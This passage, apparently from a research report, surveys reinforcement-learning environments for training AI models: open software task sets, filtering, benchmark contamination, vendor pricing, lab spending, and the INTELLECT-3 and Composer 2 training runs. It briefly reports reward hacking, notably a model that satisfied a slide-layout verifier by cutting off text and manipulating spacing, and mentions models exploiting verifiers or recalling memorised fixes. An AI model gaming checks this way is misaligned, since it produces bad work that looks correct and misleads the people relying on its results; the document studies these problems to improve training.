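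Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on rollouts from these environments raised the share of tests it passed on ProgramBench, a benchmark of the same kind, from 34.9% to 42.8%. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 55.7% using a new harness that separates studying the program from writing the code. The fine-tuned model scored 56.3% with the same harness, only 0.6 points higher. An outside actor might therefore do better to improve the harness before collecting more tasks.

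Other projects make tasks without bug reports or a record of past changes. Xiaomi's *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a pipeline whose only task-specific input is source code. The pipeline turned existing functions in 3,185 codebases into 5,545 tasks in 23 languages.

In a terminal task, a model types commands to do a job such as configuring a server or converting a set of files. There is no natural supply of solved examples comparable to GitHub's pull requests, so models write most of these tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes two methods. In one, a model proposes variations on real tasks, an agent builds them, and another agent checks them for faults and shortcuts. This produced thousands of tasks, and more than 90% of their containers built correctly.

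The other method starts from a web page about programming. An agent invents a task based on the page, builds it, runs an automatic validation program on it, and revises it until it passes. The same agent writes the task and is the first to judge it, so if it misunderstands the page, it may write tests that enforce the misunderstanding.

Models can also adjust tasks to suit the model being trained. *SETA* (2026) describes a system that makes a terminal task harder or easier, or moves it to a new setting, depending on how difficult the current version is for that model. *SWE-Hub* cites Self-Play SWE-RL, a project in which creating problems is part of training. Unlike a fixed download, these methods can replace tasks that become too easy for the model.

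### What anyone can download

The table lists the main open sets of software tasks with ready-made environments. The counts for R2E-Gym and the released part of Scale-SWE come from Fu and colleagues. R2E-Gym used models to write tests and bug reports for past code changes.

| Set | Date | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | 2,438 | 11 | Python | real fixes |
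| R2E-Gym (subset) | 2025 | 4,600 | 10 | Python | past changes, with model-written tests |
| SWE-smith | April 2025 | 50,137 | 128 | Python | mostly planted bugs |
| SWE-rebench | May 2025 | 21,336 | 3,468 | Python | real fixes |
| Scale-SWE (released part) | February 2026 | 20,200 | 1,200 | Python | real changes, with model-written tests |
| SWE-rebench V2 | February 2026 | 32,079 | 3,617 | 20 languages | real fixes |
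| OpenSWE | March 2026 | 45,320 | 12,800 | Python | real fixes |

These add up to about 176,000 tasks, roughly 86% of them in Python. The number of distinct tasks may be lower, because several sets draw on the same popular projects. The 120,000 extra tasks in SWE-rebench V2 would bring the total to nearly 300,000, but users have to build the containers for those tasks themselves.

Developers already combine these sets. *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, describes a training system that uses SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench together, with about 13,000 container images.

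Licensing is rarely an obstacle. Scale-SWE and both versions of SWE-rebench take code only from projects with permissive licences, which allow almost any use. OpenSWE selects repositories by popularity and language, and its published filters don't cover licensing, so a cautious company would have to check the licences itself.

Registries offer a wider range of tasks. People publish environments on Prime Intellect's Environments Hub as software packages that contain the tasks, the harness and the grading code. OpenEnv, from Meta and Hugging Face, provides a standard way for training software to start an environment, act in it and reset it. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym combines a collection of environments with software for running them during training. The number of entries in a registry is a poor measure of how much training material it holds, because one entry can contain any number of tasks.

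Companies have described much larger collections than they have released. Fu and colleagues note that industrial projects such as SWE-Universe keep their infrastructure private. GLM-5's developers built more than 10,000 software-engineering environments in nine languages from thousands of repositories, but their report describes them without supplying them. The public release of Scale-SWE that Fu and colleagues counted included about 20,000 of its 100,000 tasks. Baidu presents SWE-Hub as a production system "rather than releasing a static dataset". ProgramGym's developers have promised a release.

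Outside actors can't train on tasks that a report only describes, but several of these reports explain their pipelines in enough detail for a competent team to rebuild them. Alibaba's collection is still more than four times the size of all the open sets in the table, and Reflection's is even larger, with nearly one million filtered tasks of several kinds.

### How many of the tasks are useful

OpenSWE gives the best indication of how many tasks remain after filtering. After building the environments, Fu and colleagues had GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from late 2025, attempt each task four times. They used only the successful attempts at tasks it solved once or twice, which left about 9,000 of the 45,320 environments. The attempts and filtering cost $576,000, bringing the cost of the whole project to about $163 per environment used.

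This filter was for choosing examples to imitate. It is too strict for reinforcement learning, because many tasks that don't give mixed results in four attempts would do so in a larger group. But a model much stronger than GLM-4.7 would find many of the 9,000 tasks too easy. The number of useful tasks therefore depends on the model and the training method, and each new developer has to do its own filtering.

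Some tasks also stop working. When Fu and colleagues ran the reference fixes for SWE-rebench on their own machines, about 12% of the environments failed. The containers preserve most of what a project needs, but tests can still depend on the network, the hardware or the date.

### What the open supply lacks

#### Tasks that are hard but not broken

Open tasks are becoming too easy for good models. *SWE-at-Scale* compares how often four of the cheaper 2026 models solve different kinds of task:

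| Tasks | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real bugs) | 70% | 97% |
| Bugs planted with SWE-smith's two model-based methods | 25% | 80% |
| DeepSWE (written by experts) | 24% | 63% |
| SWE-at-Scale's harder variant | 17% | 37% |

The last row suggests that automatic methods can produce tasks as difficult as those written by experts. But a low score can also mean that the bug report is too vague, and the researchers didn't train a coding agent on these tasks to see whether they help.

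Faulty tasks can make a set look harder than it is, as SWE-rebench V2 shows. On a sample of 300 of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 25% and GPT-5.2 solved 17%. Badertdinov and colleagues then had a model label tasks with likely faults, such as tests that require a name missing from the description. Given three attempts, the five models they compared solved 26% to 34% of the clean tasks but only 4% to 8% of those labeled faulty. Even the clean tasks were hard for models of that generation, although leading models have improved a lot since then.

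GLM-5's developers use stronger models to tell hard problems from broken ones. In mathematics and science, they keep problems that their previous model rarely or never solves but that GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro can. This is inexpensive and sensible for a developer behind the frontier. But the developer of the strongest model has no better one to use, so if that model fails a task every time, a person may have to find out why.

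Public code can still supply very hard tasks. *SWE-sweep* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 repositories in 22 languages, with 4,068 bugs that the model has to find without bug reports and then fix. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 4.7% of them, costing about $72 per repository, and Claude Opus 5 fixed 1.3%. The median fix is seven lines in one file, so most of the difficulty probably lies in finding the bugs. Training on this benchmark would spoil it as a test, but a developer could make similar tasks from other repositories.

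#### Long tasks and realistic company systems

The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines in three files, and only a tenth of the tasks change more than 181 lines. A model that trains on such tasks gets little practice at work that takes days. ProgramGym and SWE-Hub's rebuilding tasks are much longer, but ProgramGym has only 1,648 environments and Baidu hasn't released a dataset for SWE-Hub.

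Every environment in SWE-rebench V2 also has to fit in one container. That rules out software that needs several services, an external database or a message queue, as many companies' products do. The open datasets contain no private code. The installation agents failed on some public projects because the projects needed private package registries or login details, which are common dependencies inside companies. None of these datasets can show whether a model trained only on public code does much worse on private code.

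#### Work other than coding and mathematics

Recent models train on office work, research and web searches, but these environments are harder to build because no test suite comes with the task. GLM-5's developers made search questions by linking facts from more than two million web pages. They gave a model eight attempts at each question without search and removed any question it answered correctly at least once. They also removed questions that a basic search agent could answer in a few steps. Another agent checked that each remaining question had only one correct answer.

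They also trained the model to make presentation slides, using a verifier that displayed each slide and measured the size and position of its parts. The model learned to satisfy these measurements with bad slides by cutting off text that didn't fit and manipulating the spacing. The developers had to change the display software to close these loopholes. Anyone who builds an environment for a new kind of work will have to find and fix similar problems.

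*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes environments for work such as financial analysis, in which a model searches for evidence, edits files and runs code within one task. Some of the verifiers recompute a result or compare a claim with its source, while others use rubrics or human review. Human review is expensive to reproduce at scale.

#### Verifiers that someone has checked

SWE-Gym's experts validated tests for 2,438 tasks. The larger sets rely mostly on automatic checks. SWE-rebench V2 uses judge models to remove unclear issues, with a prompt chosen because it rarely rejected good ones. In a trial with one judge, that prompt caught only about 10% of the issues that people had marked as underspecified. Three judges should catch more, but would probably still miss many.

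Alibaba's quality judge matched human labels 79% of the time, and it rated SWE-Universe about as good as SWE-rebench. SWE-bench Verified had serious flaws even after human review, so unreviewed training sets are unlikely to be cleaner.

### Overlap with benchmarks and pretraining data

If training tasks overlap with a benchmark, a higher score may not mean a better model. SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and Scale-SWE exclude every repository in the SWE-bench test used for evaluation. Fu and colleagues removed only individual SWE-bench Verified tasks from OpenSWE, so it can still include other bugs from the same projects. A model can learn a project's structure and conventions from those bugs. Yang and colleagues found that they could tune a model to do better on particular repositories with only a small loss elsewhere, so OpenSWE's benchmark results may be somewhat inflated.

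Mined tasks and their solutions come from public pull requests, so a model may have read the fix during pretraining. If it reproduces the fix from memory, the verifier will still reward it, and the update will reinforce recall instead of debugging. The risk is higher for older tasks, and those in SWE-rebench V2 date from 2014 to 2025.

Planted bugs reduce the problem but don't remove it. A bug newly created with SWE-smith has no published fix, but the correct version of the function was already online, so a model might restore it from memory. The same is true of ProgramGym, whose programs are open source. New pull requests are safer, and anyone with a working pipeline can keep collecting them. The SWE-rebench team does this for its benchmark, but a steady supply of training tasks would require far more pull requests.

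### Which kind of task trains a model best?

Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of SWE-smith task directly. For each kind, they took 1,000 tasks, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet solve as many as it could, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 507 of the successful rollouts. They then tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Source of the training bugs | Score after training |
|---|---|
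| Undoing real pull requests | 9.2% |
| Having a model rewrite a function | 8.8% |
| Mechanical changes to the code | 8.6% |
| Asking a model to insert a bug | 5.7% |

The scores are uncertain by about 1.5 to 1.8 points each way, so the first three are indistinguishable. Bugs from a simple program that cost almost nothing worked about as well as bugs based on real changes. Only the bugs that a model inserted on request were clearly worse. In a similar test, bug reports written by a model worked as well as the original ones, with scores of 7.7% and 7.8%.

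A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 500 rollouts from SWE-smith scored 28.2%, about 8 points higher than SWE-Gym's published result with a similar number of rollouts and 1 point higher than R2E-Gym's. These comparisons are less reliable because the projects also used different harnesses and different models to produce the rollouts.

Fu and colleagues compared two mined sets by training the same models on rollouts from each. With one harness, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% after training on OpenSWE and 50.2% after training on SWE-rebench. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 2.6 points, and training on both sets gave the best result, 68.0%. OpenSWE has more than twice as many tasks, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of task quality from that of task count.

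All these experiments used imitation, so they show which tasks produce good examples, but not whether a model would learn to exploit the tasks' verifiers during reinforcement learning. *CodeMidas* reports that reinforcement learning on its 5,545 automatically made tasks improved Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model by 11.7% on the expert-written DeepSWE, 17% on ProgramBench and 8.5% on a benchmark of terminal work. Using more of the tasks gave better results. A few thousand tasks were therefore enough to improve a capable model on work well outside their own format.

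None of these experiments compared a model trained on tasks that experts wrote from scratch with one trained on the same number of automatically generated tasks. A buyer would most want to see that comparison before paying for expert work.

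## What do proprietary environments and tasks cost?

In early 2026, a custom, human-built task usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and a realistic copy of a complicated office program could cost $300,000. Contracts are private, so these figures come from interviews, leaks and sellers' claims. A company can buy several thousand tasks for a few million dollars, but it also needs people who can tell good tasks from bad ones, and they are harder to find.

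### Who makes them

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report more than 35 start-ups that make environments and little else. Most have fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Some hire developers overseas to copy websites such as DoorDash, while others, such as Mechanize, specialise in software engineering.

Halluminate, a nine-person company in San Francisco, covers only finance. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, describes a task from a benchmark that the company released in August. The model has to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings. The deal's terms change along the way, so the model must find the latest instructions and leave the other clauses alone. Tasks like this aren't available on GitHub. People who work on such deals wrote and reviewed all 88 tasks in the benchmark,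 and the best of seven leading models averaged 51%.

Data contractors such as Mercor, Surge and Turing are much larger. They used to supply mainly human-labelled data and now also sell environments. One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that the contractors' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a big project faster than a lab could hire. Scale AI used to be one of the largest of these contractors. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it for $14.3 billion, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. According to Kourabi and Patel, several labs then mostly stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see their data orders, which reveal what a lab plans to teach its next model.

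Secrecy is also a reason for labs to build environments themselves, as is saving the vendor's profit margin. On a subject like AI research, their own staff are also the best experts available. Researchers at leading Chinese labs spend a meaningful part of their own time making environments because they found the local data industry's products relatively poor, according to Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Nathan Lambert, the first author of the Tülu 3 paper, wrote it after visiting most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026.

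Companies with popular products have user data that nobody else can buy. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use Gmail, Docs and Sheets, which it owns. Cursor can build tasks from its users' data. Google has also tightened its limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes these products harder to copy. An outside actor with its own product may therefore have a better source of realistic tasks than any vendor.

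### What buyers pay

The best public evidence on prices comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed nine people and got written answers from nine more. Respondents included people who sell environments and people who work at labs that use them. Sellers have a reason to quote high prices, but a researcher at one of the newer labs confirmed the usual price range for a task.

| What the buyer gets | Price | Where the figure comes from |
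|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | several interviewees, including a seller and a lab researcher |
| One very complex software task | $20,000, rarely | a seller |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | one interviewee |
| A contract at a newer lab | $300,000 to $500,000 | a lab researcher |
| A contract for one quarter | often $1 million or more | a seller |
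| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | two sellers, independently |

A $400,000 contract would buy 200 tasks at the top of the usual range or 2,000 at the bottom.

In coding, the price of a task probably includes its environment, since each environment often holds only one task. For office work, the buyer pays once for a copy of the software and then for each task that uses it. If each hosted 200 tasks, a $300,000 copy of Slack would add $1,500 to the cost of each task, and a $20,000 website would add $100.

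The buyer can reuse the website copy for later models. OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, its web-browsing system, according to Kourabi and Patel. Three hundred of them would have cost about $6 million. Cheap copies often have faults, though. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people all "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Vibe coding means having an AI model write the code with little checking.

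Some environments cost money every time a model uses them. Kourabi and Patel point out that a biology lab experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 per experiment, a group of 16 rollouts would cost $8,000, more than most vendors charge for a task that the buyer can reuse indefinitely.

The premium for exclusive rights makes sense if a seller has four or five likely customers, because selling exclusively to one means giving up income from the others. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, told Shao that four of the top five closed-source American labs were paying customers, so the market for the hardest tasks may be about that small.

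Most outside actors do not need exclusive rights, but other buyers' exclusive contracts still affect them. Kourabi and Patel report that most of these start-ups supply labs under exclusive contracts, so the best existing tasks may not be for sale. A newcomer would then have to commission new ones and wait.

### How one environment could cost $10 million

Lambert writes in Interconnects that he had heard of labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI "spending $10M+ for single environments", which is more than 30 times the price of the Slack copy. The figure is second-hand, and he doesn't say what such an environment contains.

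Both prices could be right, because "environment" can mean one program or a whole collection of programs and tasks. Suppose a lab orders a simulated bank with five complex office programs at $300,000 each and 1,000 tasks at $2,000 each. These are ordinary prices, and they add up to $3.5 million. Exclusive rights at four to five times that price would bring the total to between $14 million and $17.5 million, and someone at the lab might well call the whole simulated bank one environment.

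A long contract could have the same effect. A vendor that charges $2.5 million a quarter to keep adding tasks to one environment collects $10 million in a year.

Lambert had heard that total spending was in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which suggests that $10 million purchases are exceptional. At that price, $300 million would buy only 30 environments, and OpenAI alone has bought hundreds of websites. The AI blogger andersonbcdefg gives an intermediate figure, writing that labs regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of Salesforce and the project-tracking program Linear.

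For someone drawing up a budget, the price per task is much more informative than the price per environment.

### What the price of a task pays for

Most of the price covers labor. Software engineers build the environment, and subject specialists write the task, its expected solution and the reward criteria. The engineers and PhDs who do this work earn $50 to $200 an hour, according to andersonbcdefg. ForkLog gives similar figures from Labelbox, which supplies such specialists. About 20% of Labelbox's contractors earn more than $90 an hour, and nearly 10% earn more than $120.

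Here is an invented budget for a finance task like Halluminate's, with everyone earning $100 an hour:

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A finance specialist writes the prompt, the documents and a reference answer | 5 | $500 |
| An engineer loads the documents into the environment and writes the verifier | 2 | $200 |
| A second specialist solves the task without seeing the answer | 3 | $300 |
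| The engineer and the first specialist repair the verifier after test runs | 3 | $300 |
| A manager reviews the result | 1 | $100 |
| Total | 14 | $1,400 |

If the manager rejects one in four finished tasks, the cost of each accepted task rises to about $1,870 before the vendor's profit, close to the top of the usual range.

The second specialist's attempt, called a *blind solve*, helps distinguish very hard tasks from impossible ones when the model always fails. If a person who has only the prompt and the files can do the task, it is possible, and the lab can keep it until the model improves. A founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is a reason for suspicion without a successful blind solve. Easier tasks don't need this step because the model's own successes show that they are possible. The tasks that a strong model needs most therefore need the most human checking.

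Verifier repairs are hard to budget for because each round of testing may expose another loophole. Three hours covers two or three rounds on a simple task, but a task with dozens of files and a rubric could take days.

At $100 an hour, $200 pays for only two hours of work, which isn't enough for one person to write an original task and another to solve it. Task writers at that price presumably reuse most of their work across tasks, for instance by asking many questions about the same set of documents, or skip some of the checks. A price of $20,000 pays for 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work, which is plausible for a large software project with a carefully tested verifier.

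### Why sellers can't simply hire more experts

If each finance task takes 14 hours and one in four is rejected, producing 5,000 usable tasks would take about 93,000 hours. To deliver them within three months, a vendor would need nearly 190 people working full time. It could probably recruit them. "Finding the experts isn't that hard," one founder told Barber and Denain, "but managing them and doing quality control is hard." Another said the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality was the only thing limiting the company's revenue.

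Contractors paid per task can save hours by having a chatbot write the tasks. The results may look fine, but a model that can write a task and its answer can often solve it too, in which case the task doesn't show the buyer where the model fails. A researcher at one of the newer labs described this as a constant worry, along with keeping contractors motivated and making sure someone has verified their work.

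Reviewers are scarcer than task authors. A good reviewer has to know the subject well enough to notice an unfair requirement and know current models well enough to guess how they would cheat. A bank can supply people who know finance, but few bankers have spent months watching a model look for loopholes. Several interviewees thought that subject knowledge and long experience with leading models mattered more for writing tasks than training in machine learning.

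A vendor that doubles its task writers without doubling its reviewers will mostly produce more bad tasks. A bad task costs the buyer more than its price, because a lab also spends about $2,400 on computing for each task, by Mechanize's estimate. An outside actor can protect itself by buying a small sample, running its model on every task in it and reading the rollouts that pass. This requires a working training system and some experienced staff, and a first-time buyer may have neither.

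### A budget for 5,000 tasks

At the usual prices, 5,000 tasks cost between $1 million and $10 million. Barber and Denain don't specify whether those prices include exclusive rights, so there are two ways to work out the effect of exclusivity:

| | At $200 per task | At $2,000 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Prices as quoted | $1 million | $10 million |
| Exclusive rights, if the quoted prices are for shared tasks | $4–5 million | $40–50 million |
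| Shared tasks, if the quoted prices are for exclusive rights | $0.2–0.25 million | $2–2.5 million |

For office work, the buyer also needs software for the model to use. Twenty programs with 250 tasks each would add $0.4 million if they were simple websites and $6 million if they were all as complex as Slack.

At 16 tasks per step, 5,000 tasks last about 310 steps without repeats. The 1,000-step run in the earlier example uses 16,000 tasks, which would cost $3.2 million to $32 million if the seller had matched the difficulty of every task to the buyer's model. If the buyer instead bought off-the-shelf tasks and only a quarter were at the right difficulty, the run would cost four times as much.

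Automatic methods can be far cheaper, but the cost of filtering reduces the saving. OpenSWE cost $163 for each environment used. At that rate, 5,000 environments would cost about $0.8 million, nearly as much as the same number of the cheapest human-written tasks.

A sensible outside actor would probably use free or automatically made tasks for ordinary programming and pay for a few hundred expert tasks of a kind that nobody gives away, such as work across several company systems. At $2,000 each, 500 tasks would cost $1 million. The buyer would still have to guess how much that spending improves the model.

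### What the labs spend in total

The best-known figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain cite this report, but it doesn't establish how much Anthropic went on to spend. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, which would mean growth of about 50% a year.

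The OpenAI figure includes spending on experts whose work is unrelated to environments. Even so, it is only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 spending on computing for research and development. That comparison relies on a projection quoted by Barber and Denain, which puts the computing spending at $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the year before.

Later evidence comes from sellers' revenue. The Information saw financial documents showing that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About $560 million (91%) came from companies that build foundation models. These are gross figures. SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 that Mercor's revenue figures count everything customers pay, including a significant share that goes to the experts. The figures also cover every kind of training data, not just environments and tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge's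 revenue is close to $1 billion a year.

These two contractors' combined revenues suggest that AI companies spend around $2 billion a year through them alone on expert work of all kinds. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this goes to environments, although Scale AI wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved them. Lambert had heard that each of the biggest labs spends hundreds of millions of dollars on environments, which seems plausible, and $1 billion isn't far-fetched.

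The smaller customers are better evidence of what an outside actor can get. Mercor has told potential investors that it also sells to newer companies such as Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab, and Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sells to some Chinese labs. A company can therefore buy this work without being as large as OpenAI, provided a vendor is willing to sell to it.

### New sellers and new money

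Investors kept funding new suppliers throughout 2026. Plato, which makes simulated office jobs, will use part of its new money to pay professionals to recreate their own work (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Bespoke Labs builds imitation companies with code, support tickets and email, and its backers include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Alterra Labs, the latest of these companies to announce a round, has a founder who left medical school in his final year to build medical environments (Shao, 2026, *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round*).

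| Company | Announced in 2026 | Amount raised | What it simulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeptune | March | $43 million | workplaces |
| Patronus AI | June | $50 million | settings for stress-testing agents |
| Bespoke Labs | July | $40 million, including an earlier round | whole companies |
| Halluminate | October | $30 million | finance |
| Plato | October | $16 million | office jobs |
| Alterra Labs | November | $12.5 million | medicine |

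These rounds add up to about $190 million, roughly a third of what makers of foundation models paid Mercor in six months. Another start-up, Fleet, was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million. A person familiar with the talks told The Information that Fleet's annualised revenue had grown from $1 million late the previous year to more than $60 million. Fleet calculates this figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so revenue that quarter was about $15 million.

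Wu told Shao that Halluminate's revenue had passed the "mid-eight figures" a year, or roughly $50 million, and that the company was profitable. If so, it earns more than $5 million for each of its nine employees, though it also relies on a network of outside experts. Both figures come from companies or people close to them at a time when they were raising money. They show strong demand, but revenue can grow quickly whether prices are rising or falling.

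### Are prices rising or falling?

Prices may fall, partly because more than 35 start-ups compete for a handful of large customers. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic deliberately encourages this competition. Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer and sometimes advises on how to build environments. Kourabi and Patel also believe Anthropic requires most vendors to use particular sandbox software, which would make vendors easier to replace. Investors who cover a start-up's losses are also in effect paying part of the lab's bill.

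andersonbcdefg argues that the whole business won't last. Labs once paid low-wage workers to label text, and dropped many of them when models learned to do it better. Environments could go the same way, because once a model has a skill it can produce unlimited cheap examples of that skill, and nobody needs to buy more. The obvious websites already have copies. Unemployed programmers with coding models can make more of them, and free collections such as Prime Intellect's force any paid environment to be much better than what anyone can download. The blogger expects the longest-lasting businesses to be those that connect labs with experts, such as Mercor and Surge, and doubts that even they will last forever.

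Events in 2026 fit part of this argument. Mercor, which supplies experts, agreed to buy the specialist Deeptune only four months after Deeptune had raised $43 million. But the growth of Fleet and Halluminate suggests that labs were still paying for new environments well after the simplest ones had become common.

Wu attributes this to the work getting harder. He estimates that Halluminate has to double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful to leading models, with longer tasks, harder reasoning and more files. If cost rose in proportion to complexity, the successor to a $2,000 task would cost $5,700 to $8,000 a year later. The real increase is probably smaller, because Wu sells the environments he says are needed and better tools may let his staff build more in the same time. Experts' pay also pushes costs up. Labelbox, also a seller, expected top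 experts' rates to reach $150 to $250 an hour within 18 months, according to ForkLog.

Each kind of task will most likely get cheaper over time, while tasks that challenge the best models stay expensive or become more so. Someone improving a mid-sized open model can save money by buying last year's tasks, which may still be hard enough for it. Someone who obtains a leading lab's weights can't save money this way, because the lab has probably already trained the model on similar tasks. They would have to compete with the labs for the newest ones.

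## How far have outside developers got with other people's weights?

At least two outside developers have started from another developer's weights and produced a better model than that developer's own release, on the kinds of task they trained for. Prime Intellect did so in late 2025 with INTELLECT-3, using free tasks in mathematics, science and programming. Cursor did so in March 2026 with Composer 2, using private tasks modelled on real sessions in its coding product. Both companies described their methods in detail, but we cannot fully separate the effect of the tasks from that of everything else they did.

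### INTELLECT-3: free tasks on Z.ai's weights

Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which Z.ai had trained to predict text and then published. The model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Z.ai had already turned the same base into a finished model, GLM-4.5-Air, so we can compare the models that two teams built from the same weights.

Senghaas and colleagues assembled these tasks for reinforcement learning:

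| Subject | Tasks | What the model does | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | solves hard problems | answer checker, then a judge model |
| Coding | 8,600 | writes short Python programs | up to 15 tests per problem |
| Science | 29,300 | answers physics, chemistry and biology questions | answer checker and a judge model |
| Logic | 11,600 | solves 29 kinds of puzzle and game, such as Sudoku | a checker for each kind |
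| Web research | 2,200 | answers questions that take several searches | whether the answer is correct |
| Software engineering | not stated | fixes issues in GitHub projects | the project's own tests |

Apart from software engineering, that makes about 73,000 tasks. Nearly all came from collections that other people had published, including four for mathematics. Prime Intellect mostly selected the tasks, packaged them as environments and made the verifiers reliable. To estimate difficulty, it had small Qwen models attempt each mathematics, coding, science and logic problem 8 or 16 times, then used the pass rates to filter out easy ones. This takes much less compute than running the large model on everything, but a problem that is hard for a 4-billion-parameter model may be easy for one with 106 billion.

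The whole project, including SFT and trial runs, took two months on 512 H200 GPUs, or about 740,000 GPU-hours if they ran continuously. For reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect used 480 of the GPUs, with 352 generating rollouts and 128 updating the weights. Each step covered 256 tasks with 16 rollouts each and took about 25 minutes, or roughly three GPU-minutes per rollout. At that speed, a run using only the 73,000 tasks would complete one pass in 285 steps, or about five days.

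The finished model beat Z.ai's version on all six benchmarks that Prime Intellect reported. The table also includes Z.ai's GLM-4.5, which is about three times as large, and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's reasoning model:

| Benchmark | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 83.2 |
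| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programs) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.5 | 75.3 |

INTELLECT-3 leads GLM-4.5-Air by 6 to 8 points in mathematics, programming and broad knowledge, but by only about 1 point on the two hardest tests of expert knowledge. Z.ai's next model, GLM-4.6, scored higher than INTELLECT-3 on five of the six tests, though it has more than three times as many parameters.

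The run is good evidence that free tasks are enough to train a model to reason. Prime Intellect also trained the model to repair software and search the web, but its results table has no benchmark for either, so the run provides hardly any evidence of how much free tasks improve a programming agent.

### How much of INTELLECT-3 came from imitation?

Before any reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect trained the base model on about 6 million example answers, or 217 billion tokens. The two main sources, from NVIDIA and a group called a-m-team, contain reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1-0528. A shorter second stage added about 165,000 examples of using tools, fixing software and solving tasks from Prime Intellect's own environments. So although the environments were all open, the run also depended on training data generated by a third company's model.

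Senghaas and colleagues plotted the model's scores on five benchmarks every 15 steps during reinforcement learning. The scores generally rose, so reinforcement learning added something that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) hadn't. But the team didn't tabulate the SFT model's scores, and comparing the final model with GLM-4.5-Air combines the effects of both stages.

INTELLECT-3 scored 7 to 15 points higher than its teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528, on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, where RLVR works best, and slightly lower on the two expert-knowledge tests. This would fit with imitation bringing the model near its teacher's level and reinforcement learning then improving it further in the subjects with good verifiers. But the comparison is only rough evidence, because a student can also overtake its teacher through SFT alone, for instance if whoever built the dataset kept only the teacher's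 best answers.

A smaller test separates the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning a little better. To check that the web-research environment worked, Prime Intellect fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 884 examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 122 steps. The model's average reward rose during those steps, but this was on the training tasks, and the gain on unfamiliar questions could be smaller.

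Rewards and benchmark scores were still rising at the end of INTELLECT-3's main run. More training on the same environments would probably have improved the model, so the supply of tasks was evidently not yet limiting it.

### Composer 2: private tasks on Kimi K2.5

Cursor, by contrast, wanted a model for one product, a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor. It compared three open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 (from the Chinese company Moonshot), GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on their knowledge of programming libraries, how well they kept track of a long series of edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi K2.5 knew the most about libraries, but DeepSeek V3.2 did better on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi partly because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

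Cursor ignored the candidate models' scores as coding agents because reinforcement learning can change those abilities so much. In effect, it relied on the existing model for knowledge and expected to train the skills itself.

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Cursor continued its pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, then added a short stage of SFT and finally reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning tasks followed the most common uses of Cursor's product and included kinds of software work that public benchmarks leave out. The model used the same tools as Cursor's customers' agent, and Cursor ran a second copy of its production servers so that tools such as code search would behave as they do for users. Cursor gave the model more of the harder tasks as the run went on.

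Cursor rewarded the model for good coding style and clear communication as well as for test results, and penalised bad habits such as leaving its own to-do lists unfinished. Another penalty rose with effort, steeply at first and then more slowly, which taught the model to finish easy requests quickly but keep working on hard ones.

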